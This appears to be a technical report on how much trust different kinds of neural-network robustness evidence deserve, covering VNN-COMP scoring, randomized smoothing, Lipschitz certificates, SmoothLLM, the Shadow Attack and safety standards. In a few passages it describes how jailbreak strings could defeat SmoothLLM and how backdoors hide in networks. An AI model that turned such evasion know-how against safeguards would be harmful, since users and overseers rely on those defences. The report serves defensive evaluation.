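Under the exact check, NNV won the CIFAR-100 benchmark with "holds" answers on 190 of 200 problems and no counterexamples. α,β-CROWN came second with 100 proofs and 29 counterexamples. Under the looser check, 19 of NNV's 190 "holds" answers had counterexamples, and its score on the benchmark fell from 100 to 0. The change in results on this benchmark alone swapped fifth and sixth place in the rankings.

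The totals also show that NNV answered "holds" on all 171 problems for which no tool had an accepted counterexample. α,β-CROWN proved the property for 100 of them. The other 71 answers may well be true, but α,β-CROWN, the strongest proof method in the contest, could not confirm them in 100 seconds each.

Kaulen and colleagues do not specify which of NNV's methods produced these answers. It was probably the conformal method, because NNV settled only one problem on the similar TinyImageNet benchmark, and its other methods would have had to beat α,β-CROWN by a wide margin here. If so, the 19 answers need not contradict anything the team claimed, because a conformal bound allows a small share of the perturbed images to fail, and a counterexample is one such image. The mistake was to record a claim about most perturbed images as an answer to a question about all of them.

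### What an unproven "holds" earns

Under the competition's scoring, an unproven "holds" pays if it is right more than fifteen times in sixteen (93.75%), provided that someone always catches the wrong ones. Suppose an answer is right with probability p and the organisers detect a wrong answer with probability d. A detected error costs 150 points and everything else earns ten, so the expected number of points is

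10 − 160 × d × (1 − p).

If half of all errors go undetected, guessing scores higher on average than answering "unknown" when the guess has more than an 87.5% chance of being right. If three quarters go undetected, the threshold falls to 75%. If fewer than one error in sixteen is caught, even a wrong answer scores higher on average than "unknown".

On safeNLP, under the exact check, the organisers penalised only 21 of the 403 answers that the looser check later overturned. SobolBox earned 3,820 points for the other 382 and lost 3,150 for the 21, a net gain of 670 points from answers that counterexamples contradicted. On at least 362 problems, SobolBox earned points for answering "holds" and α,β-CROWN earned points for answering "violated". The organisers apparently considered these counterexamples too marginal to overrule another tool but good enough to earn points for the tool that found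 them.

Tools that use proof methods also benefited. For the 2025 contest, the α,β-CROWN team contributed 50 new SoundnessBench problems, all designed to have counterexamples. CORA still received credit for 18 proofs on them and NeuralSAT for 12 under the exact check, but all 30 became penalties under the looser check.

A second rule limits the penalty for guessing by setting a tool's score on a benchmark to zero if its points there add up to less than zero. SobolBox's points on safeNLP added up to −54,170 under the looser check, but this lowered its overall score by only the 64 points that safeNLP had contributed under the exact check. A tool that cannot solve any problem in a benchmark therefore can't lower its score by guessing on all of them.

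A program that printed "holds" for every problem, without opening the network file, would have done surprisingly well on some benchmarks:

- **Vision transformers.** No tool reported a counterexample to any of the 200 problems. The program would have earned 2,000 points, compared with 1,250 for the actual winner, α,β-CROWN.
- **Object detection (Yolo).** There were 72 problems and again no counterexamples. The program would have beaten NNV, which won with 71 "holds" answers.
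- **Database systems (NN4Sys).** α,β-CROWN proved all 194 problems, and the program would have tied with it.

It would have scored zero on most other benchmarks and finished last in the regular track. The rules therefore discourage blind guessing over a whole contest, but they do so poorly on individual benchmarks, especially those whose designers removed the problems with known counterexamples.

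Kaulen and colleagues list more rigorous soundness tests among their ideas for future contests, and say the organisers will explore using the true answers where these are known in advance. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026), the call for the next edition, announced procedures broadly similar to earlier ones. The 2026 instructions ask teams to discuss their tools' assumptions and limitations in separate papers rather than in the results.

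### Smoothing with noise chosen for each input

Randomized smoothing normally uses one noise level σ for all inputs. Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020), in *Data Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, argued that a single σ is too small for images far from a class boundary and too large for images close to one. They chose σ separately for each image:

1. Start from a common σ and draw noisy copies of the image.
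2. Average the network's class scores over the copies and compute the certified radius from the two highest averages.
3. Change σ in the direction that increases the radius, and repeat a set number of times.
4. Run Cohen and colleagues' procedure with the resulting σ and report its radius.

They reported that, without any retraining, certified accuracy was 5.4% higher than the best baseline on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, and 2.8% higher on ImageNet. When they also used the method in training, certified accuracy at radius 0.25 was 68.3% on CIFAR-10 and 64.2% on ImageNet.

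Step 4 uses a theorem that holds only if σ is the same for all inputs. If the attacker perturbs the image, the method picks a new σ, and the certificate for the old σ doesn't cover the classifier that uses the new one.

This can produce a false certificate. For example, suppose a network with one input x returns class B if x is between 0.9 and 1.1 and class A everywhere else, and the search starts at σ = 0.12.

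- At x = 0, raising σ increases the radius. With σ = 1, class A has about 95.2% of the votes, and the formula gives a radius of 1.66.
- At x = 1, lowering σ increases the radius, because more copies then stay inside the narrow interval. With σ = 0.05, class B has about 95.4% of the votes.

The certificate at 0 covers every input within 1.66 of it, including x = 1, but the classifier returns B there. If σ were 1 everywhere, class A would get 92% of the votes at x = 1, and the certificate would be true.

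Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann later analyzed input-dependent smoothing and concluded that such methods lacked formal guarantees, so their certificates were not justified. They also showed that the problem grows with the number of input values, and that σ must vary very slowly for a similar theorem to hold.

This happens because high-dimensional noise has a nearly constant length. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, that length is about 55.4σ and typically varies by only 0.7σ. If σ is 10% larger at a neighbouring image, the noise there is about 5.5σ longer, so the two distributions of noisy copies hardly overlap, and the votes around one image provide almost no information about the votes around the other. If σ is only 1% larger, the noise is about 0.55σ longer and most of the overlap remains.

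In the version they published in 2022, Alfarra and colleagues accepted the point and stated that existing methods do not directly give the classifier a sound certificate. They added a memory of inputs the classifier has already certified, which it uses to keep new answers consistent with earlier certificates. This restores the guarantee, but an answer can then depend on which inputs came before it.

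Here the mistake was in the paper itself, which reported the radii as certified. It is unknown how many of the original certificates are false. The objection invalidates the proof, but a smoothed classifier can be robust without one.

### Lipschitz constants that are too small

A Lipschitz certifier compares an input's margin with the Lipschitz constant times epsilon. This check is sound only if the constant is not an underestimate. Computing the constant requires the spectral norm of each layer's weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector.

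Murray explains that programs can only approximate this norm, and that the common method, power iteration, approaches it from below. Power iteration repeatedly multiplies a starting vector by the matrix and its transpose, which turns the vector towards the direction that the matrix stretches most. The estimate is the factor by which the matrix stretches the current vector, and this factor can't exceed the maximum.

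Take a matrix that stretches one direction by a factor of 10 and the perpendicular direction by 9, and a starting vector that points mostly in the second direction, with components 0.1 and 1:

| Rounds | Power iteration | True norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.01 | 10 |
| 5 | 9.08 | 10 |
| 10 | 9.42 | 10 |
| 20 | 9.98 | 10 |

Someone who stops when the estimate barely changes might stop within the first five rounds, over which it rises by only 0.07. After ten rounds, with an epsilon of 0.5, the certifier would accept any input with a margin above 4.71. But if the margin can fall at a rate of 10, an input with a margin of 4.8 can have a counterexample within 0.5. The errors multiply across the layers of a deep network, so if the estimates for three layers are each 5.8% too low, the certified radius is about 20% too large.

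CLEVER can underestimate the constant in the same way, but its developers call their result an estimate, while developers of Lipschitz certifiers call theirs a certificate. Tobler and colleagues, whose formally verified 2025 certifier Murray tested, objected that power iteration does not guarantee soundness and that earlier implementations could be exploited in certain circumstances. Calling the result a certificate was an overclaim by developers, though probably an unwitting one. For ordinary networks, enough rounds of power iteration usually bring the estimate very close to the true norm, so the effect on published accuracies is probably small. However, an attacker who supplies the weights can make convergence as slow as they like.

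Tobler and colleagues replaced power iteration with Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. Gram iteration multiplies the matrix by its own transpose, then does the same with each result. At each step, it takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, then a further root to undo the repeated squaring. For the matrix above, the successive estimates are 13.45, 11.34, 10.46, 10.11 and 10.01. A program that stops early gets a constant that is too large, so it certifies fewer inputs, but stopping early does not cause false certificates.

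Their certifier does this in exact fractions, which Murray calls prohibitively slow at scale. He runs the same iteration in 64-bit arithmetic, tracks the rounding error, and proves that the result never falls below the true norm. He found this orders of magnitude faster. It fixes the constant, but not the rounding in the deployed network, which produced the false certificates that Murray found.

### SmoothLLM's assumption about the attack

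Robey and colleagues introduced SmoothLLM in 2023 as a defence against jailbreaks, some of which add a string of odd characters to the end of a harmful request. SmoothLLM makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes a share of the characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. If most of the responses are not jailbroken, it returns one of those.

SmoothLLM resembles randomized smoothing, whose theorem holds for any base classifier. However, SmoothLLM's guarantee assumes that the attack string is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack always fails once at least k of its characters have changed. Under this assumption, the probability that the defence works follows from how often random changes alter at least k characters of the string.

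For example, suppose a prompt has 200 characters, 100 of which are the attack string, and the defence changes 20 characters in each of 11 copies. If k is 5, each copy has a more than 99% chance of having enough changes in the string to make the attack fail. The chance that the attack wins the majority vote is then less than one in a million.

Now suppose the attack still works 40% of the time when five or more characters have changed. It then fails on about 60% of the copies, and a majority vote of 11 copies stops it only about 75% of the time. If the attack still works 60% of the time, the vote stops it only about a quarter of the time, and adding copies lowers that rate because the attack becomes more likely to succeed on most of them.

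SmoothLLM's guarantee is correct for attacks that rely on a fragile string, meaning one that stops working when enough of its characters are changed. It is not a worst-case guarantee, because an attacker can look for a string that survives the changes, and jailbreaks written in ordinary language may have no fragile string at all. Robey and colleagues stated the assumption of fragility openly and based it on experiments with known attacks. Anyone who cites SmoothLLM as "certified" against jailbreaks without mentioning this assumption is making a stronger claim than the paper does.

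*Towards Realistic Guarantees*, a 2025 paper on the same defence, argues that the assumption rarely holds in practice. It allows the attack to succeed with a small probability after k changes and derives a weaker guarantee. That probability has to be estimated by testing particular attacks, so the guarantee is only as general as those tests.

### Valid certificates for wrong answers

In 2020, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein published the "Shadow Attack" on certified classifiers. It searches for changes to an image that are hard to see but large in total, such as smooth shifts in brightness or colour. The classifier assigns the altered image the wrong class, and the certification procedure issues a strong certificate for that class. This does not contradict the certification theorems, because the altered image lies outside the certified radius of the original.

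A small change in brightness can move an image out of its certified region. Raising every value of a CIFAR-10 image by five brightness levels out of 255 moves it by 5/255 × √3,072, or about 1.09, in Euclidean distance. An ordinary ImageNet photograph has many more values, so raising each by just one level moves it by 1.52. Cohen and colleagues' best classifiers certified 49% of ImageNet photographs at a radius of 0.5, which is too small to cover that one-level change.

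A certificate for an input x' covers only the claim that no input within a distance R of x' changes the classifier's answer. It doesn't cover whether the answer is right or whether x' is an unaltered image. On a test set this causes no confusion, because researchers know the correct labels and count an image only if it is both certified and correctly classified. A deployed system has no labels, and an attacker could fool it if it treats a large radius as a sign that the input is genuine or the answer correct. Ghiasi and colleagues showed that an attacker can produce a large radius on purpose.

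The designers of these classifiers claimed robustness within a radius, and that claim still holds. Users made the error by reading more into it. The phrase "breaking certified defenses" in the paper's title could also mislead readers by suggesting that the certificates were false, though no certificate in the sense of the theorem turned out to be.

### Tables that rank different grades together

The competition's table of "unsat" answers is the clearest example of a ranking that mixes grades. Under the exact check, SobolBox ranked third with 1,122 answers, ahead of PyRAT with 1,074, although PyRAT's method produces proofs and SobolBox's developer had called his own answers unsound. The table doesn't mark the difference. The mixing is less visible in Alfarra and colleagues' results, which compared radii from a theorem that applied with better-looking radii from one that didn't.

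Researchers also compare randomized smoothing with deterministic verifiers. The chance that a smoothing certificate is false matters little here, because correcting for it usually changes certified accuracy by much less than the difference between methods. A footnote with alpha and the number of samples is enough. The larger difference is that the deterministic figure describes the network itself, while the smoothing figure describes a majority vote that can take thousands of runs of the network per input.

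Sampled claims don't belong in the same column as either of these, even if their confidence is very high. The 19 contradicted answers on CIFAR-100 and the 403 on safeNLP are far more errors than any alpha in use would allow. The competition could simply add a fourth answer, such as "no violation found", with its own column and few or no points. NNV's and SobolBox's developers had already given the organisers the information needed to assign it.

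### Wording that fits the evidence

The last column gives a sentence that each developer, organiser or user could have written without any further experiments.

| Case | What the record or the reader had | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | "Unsat", counted as a proof | "Sampling and local search found no violation. We have no bound on the chance that one exists." |
| NNV's conformal method | "Holds", counted as a proof | "With confidence 1 − δ, at most a share θ of perturbations drawn from this distribution change the class." |
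| Noise chosen per input | "68.3% certified accuracy at radius 0.25" | "For 68.3% of images, the fixed-noise formula gives a radius of at least 0.25 and the class is correct. The formula is not proven for a σ that varies." |
| Power iteration | "Certified robust" | "Robust if our estimate of the Lipschitz constant is not too low." |
| SmoothLLM | "Guaranteed to stop jailbreaks" | "Stops an attack with at least this probability if changing k characters of its string always defeats it." |
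| Certificates for wrong answers | "Certified, so the label is correct" | "No input within R of the one received changes the answer. The answer itself may be wrong." |
| Mixed tables | One column headed "verified" | Separate columns for proofs, for certificates with their alpha, and for sampled claims with their θ and δ, each naming the classifier it covers. |

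## How standards and safety proposals rank the grades

Separate columns for proofs, certificates and sampled claims work only if people agree on what belongs in each. Standards bodies, survey writers and AI safety researchers each classify the evidence differently, and only the safety researchers rank it by strength.

### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

The international standards organisations ISO and IEC are writing a joint series on assessing the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (ISO/IEC, 2021) is a technical report that gives background on existing methods and groups them into statistical, formal and empirical ones. Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) is a full international standard on formal methods. Under this standard, an assessment can end in a mathematical proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result, which correspond to a verifier's "holds", "violated" and "unknown".

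ISO/IEC (2025) circulated a draft of part 3, on statistical methods, in December 2025. ISO/IEC closed the vote on it on 28 April 2026, and the final wording may differ. Under the draft, an organisation that assesses a network must do the following:

- define the intended domain of use, for example German as spoken in Germany for a speech recogniser
- state whether the assessment concerns unusual inputs inside that domain or inputs from outside it
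- specify how the output may change under a perturbation, if the chosen method needs this
- set a pass threshold before the assessment and justify it
- document and justify how it chose or generated the data.

ISO/IEC also recommend a new assessment when a network moves to different hardware or software. That assessment has to account for the reordering of calculations, which Szász and colleagues exploited in their backdoors.

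The draft sets no minimum sample size or confidence level. Suppose an organisation chooses a threshold of 0.1%, draws 100 perturbed inputs and sees no failures. The measured failure rate is zero, so the system passes. But at 95% confidence, the binomial upper bound on the true failure rate is about 3%, thirty times the threshold.

The draft's "statistical methods" include failure rates on samples, adaptive multilevel splitting, a Lipschitz estimate from extreme value theory much like CLEVER, and gradient attacks such as PGD. ISO/IEC recommend the Lipschitz estimate only for comparing models, which is sensible because there is no bound on its error. For multilevel splitting, however, an organisation may call the system robust if the estimated failure probability is below the threshold. The same caution should apply here, because this estimate has no error bound either. On Network C, the variant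 of Network B from the section on estimates, most runs would return zero although some inputs fail.

The draft's clause on measuring adversarial robustness is two sentences long and doesn't require an attack adapted to the network. The draft doesn't mention randomized smoothing, which would be hard to place because it draws samples like a statistical method but relies on a theorem that covers every input in the perturbation set.

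### Deterministic and probabilistic certificates

Li and colleagues classify only methods that certify robustness. They first separate complete from incomplete verification, then deterministic from probabilistic. At the time of their survey, no method was both complete and probabilistic.

| | Largest datasets in the survey | What it certifies |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, deterministic | CIFAR-10 | The network |
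| Incomplete, deterministic | Tiny ImageNet | The network |
| Incomplete, probabilistic | ImageNet | A smoothed version of the network |

Complete and incomplete verifiers give equally good proofs, so the first division does not rank them by strength. It reflects a trade-off between speed and tight bounds. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier is guaranteed to certify even a fixed fraction of the radius that a complete one can.

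The second division separates proofs from certificates with a failure probability alpha. Both must cover the worst case, so the taxonomy excludes bounds on the share of failing inputs.

### The levels in "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI"

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes an explicit ranking of guarantees. It calls for developers to give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees built from three parts: a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification within the model.

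They place verifiers on eleven levels. The last column below gives the closest match among the five grades of evidence.

| Level | What the verifier provides | Closest match |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee | None |
| 1 | Ad hoc tests | An attack that found nothing, with settings its users chose |
| 2 | A standard set of tests, comparable across systems | An attack that found nothing, from a fixed suite such as AutoAttack |
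| 3 | Test templates filled in at random | A sampled claim without an error bound |
| 4 | An automated search that uses the system's responses to generate new tests (black-box fuzzing) | An attack that found nothing and used only the network's scores |
| 5 | The same, also using the system's internal states (white-box fuzzing) | A gradient attack that found nothing |
| 6 | Probabilistic inference that would cover every input if it ran forever | A sampled claim without an error bound, such as a multilevel splitting estimate |
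| 7 | White-box fuzzing with the same eventual coverage | PGD with unlimited random restarts |
| 8 | The same, with a formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite run | A sampled claim with an error bound |
| 9 | A sound bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero | A sound proof, complete or incomplete; a probabilistically sound certificate, if alpha counts towards the bound |
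| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check | The three-case proof for Network A |

Dalrymple and colleagues write that strong guarantees need level 8, 9 or 10. Their definition of a guaranteed safe system is looser because it also includes guarantees that hold only in the limit of unlimited computation.

A user can conclude little about a finite run from such a guarantee. If PGD restarted forever from random points in the square, it would eventually land in Network B's failing corner, so this method fits level 7. With 20 restarts, PGD misses the corner about 97.5% of the time. A user who stops after an hour without finding a counterexample has level 1 evidence, although the search was probably much better.

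One tool can also fit several levels. AutoAttack is a standard set of tests (level 2) that includes both a search that uses only scores (level 4) and gradient attacks (level 5).

Level 9 includes claims that give very different protection against an attacker. PROVEN's certificate is a calculated bound on the share of random perturbations that change the class, while a worst-case proof shows that none do. Dalrymple and colleagues would account for this difference through the world model. If the model includes an attacker who chooses the worst input, PROVEN's bound no longer applies, because it assumes random perturbations.

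World models and specifications have their own scales, from 0 to 5 and 0 to 7 respectively. A typical robustness proof would reach level 9 for its verifier but only level 3 for its specification, which covers hand-written specifications of limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise. The proof doesn't model what happens after the network gives its answer. So even within this framework, a user can't judge how safe a system is from the verifier's level alone.

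*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists systems guaranteed to meet a specification together with systems that meet it with a guaranteed probability, and does not rank one kind of guarantee above the other.

### The case for a single ranking

The argument for putting proofs first is that a tester can never be sure of searching better than a future attacker. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI had ChatGPT evaluated for months before release, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day. Developers can also hide a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing its trigger.

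The same order follows logically, because for the same network and perturbation set, a valid proof implies every weaker claim, but neither a tiny share of failing inputs nor a failed attack implies the proof. Randomized smoothing ranks very close to the top because its certificates also cover every input in the set, with a chance alpha of being wrong.

In practice, the claims that people compare are seldom about the same network and the same set of inputs. For example, a company might use a large language model to answer customers and a small classifier to filter their messages. It has a proof that the classifier's output stays the same within a tiny distance of 1,000 test sentences. It also has a bound, at 99.9% confidence, that the whole system breaks company policy on at most 0.1% of requests like last month's. Most customers would learn more from the bound than from the proof, because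 the bound concerns the system they use. Neither would help much against a new jailbreak, which is unlikely to be close to a test sentence or to resemble last month's requests.

A "violated" verdict is also less informative than a bound on the share of failing inputs. Meng and colleagues note that worst-case verification gives no information about the percentage of inputs that fail. A complete verifier would return "violated" both for Network B, which fails on 0.0078% of its square, and for a network that fails on half of it, although the difference matters to someone concerned about random noise.

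A proof can be valid even when its specification describes the wrong property. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure that normally tracks harm may stop doing so once a system optimises for it. They also note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical properties of the hardware that the proofs did not cover. They reason that if the world model is wrong with probability at most e at each step, a proof covering n steps supports a probability of at least (1 − e)ⁿ that the proven property holds in the real world. With e = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, that is about 37%.

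But weaker evidence also depends on a specification. A tester who draws random samples has to decide what counts as a failure, and an attacker's success depends on the chosen perturbation set. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. A bad specification therefore lowers the value of a proof without making sampling any better.

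A smoothing certificate with an alpha of one in a billion may be more dependable than a proof from unaudited software. Setting alpha that low only slightly reduces the largest radius the certificate can cover. Proof tools have no comparable stated error rate, and SoundnessBench found false proofs from three well-known verifiers.

However, alpha bounds only the chance of an error from unlucky samples. Smoothing software can also have bugs, and Voráček and Hein produced false certificates by exploiting its rounding. If the chance of a serious bug is one in a hundred, lowering alpha from one in a thousand to one in a billion reduces the total risk only from about 1.1% to 1%. The comparison then depends on which program is easier to check.

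One advantage of smoothing is that its own code is short, so a second team can write it independently and run it with new random numbers. If a user accepts a certificate only when two independent runs both issue it, the chance that unlucky samples produce a false one is at most alpha squared, or one in a million for an alpha of 0.001.

Dalrymple and colleagues consider level 9 sufficient for formal proofs because a few hundred lines of code can check such a proof, so people need to understand only the checker. But most neural network verifiers don't yet output proofs that an independent program can check.

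The ranking therefore holds when two claims concern the same function and inputs and the software behind both is equally trustworthy. When any of these differ, the grade alone isn't enough to determine which claim is more useful. Against an adaptive attacker, though, even a very small bound on the share of inputs that fail cannot replace a worst-case claim.

### What a claim has to state

A reader can work out the grade of a claim, and compare it with others, from five fields:

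- **Function.** The claim should name the network version and say whether it covers the network itself or a majority vote. It should also say whether it concerns exact arithmetic or a particular deployed program.
- **Input set.** This means the test inputs, the distance and epsilon, or the distribution from which the tester drew samples.
- **Quantifier.** The claim may cover every input, all but a stated share, or only the inputs that someone tried. Weng and colleagues reported an improvement of up to about 75% over CROWN's certificates, but their figure compares a claim about 99.99% of perturbations with one about all of them.
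- **Source and size of error.** For a certificate or a sampled bound, this includes alpha or the confidence level. For proofs, the size is usually unknown, and the claim should say so.
- **Undecided cases.** This is the number of inputs with neither a proof nor a counterexample.

The error field matters even for very large samples. Dalrymple and colleagues write that if an autonomous vehicle drives a million miles without intervention, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. If failures are independent, that bound holds with only 63% confidence. The upper bound at 95% confidence is about three failures per million miles.

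The table fills in the fields for one example of each grade. Three rows use the adversarially trained digit network from the bracketing section and the same 200 test images. The smoothing row uses Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results, and the sampling row uses an assumed result of no failures in 10,000 uniform samples of Network B.

| Grade | Function | Input set | Quantifier | Source and size of error | Undecided |
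|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete proof (branch and bound with cutting planes, 200 seconds per problem) | Digit network in exact arithmetic | 200 images, each pixel value within 0.3 | Every input, for 144 images | Bugs and rounding in the verifier; size unknown | 9 images |
| Sound but incomplete proof (CROWN without splitting) | Same | Same | Every input, for 2 images | Same | 151 images |
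| Probabilistically sound certificate | Majority vote of an ImageNet classifier under noise with σ = 0.25 | 500 images, Euclidean distance below 0.5 | Every input, for about 245 images | Unlucky samples: at most 0.5 false certificates expected (alpha = 0.001). Rounding in the noise: size unknown | About 90 images with the right class but too small a radius, plus any abstentions |
| Sampled claim with a bound | Network B as run in floating point | The square around (0, 0), sampled uniformly | At least 99.97% of inputs | An unlucky sample, in at most 5% of such tests | Up to 0.03% of the square |
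| Attack that found nothing (PGD) | Digit network as run during the attack | Same 200 images and distance as for the proofs | Only the inputs PGD tried, for 153 images | Missed counterexamples; no limit | All 153 images |

The undecided counts for the two proof methods use PGD's counterexamples. Without those counterexamples, a reader who saw only CROWN's two proofs couldn't tell whether the network was fragile or hard to verify.

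An organisation that followed the draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 would already record much of the input set, and the pass threshold it set would limit the share of failures it accepts. If the standard also required it to report the sample size, the number of failures and a confidence level, readers could calculate the error of a sampled claim.
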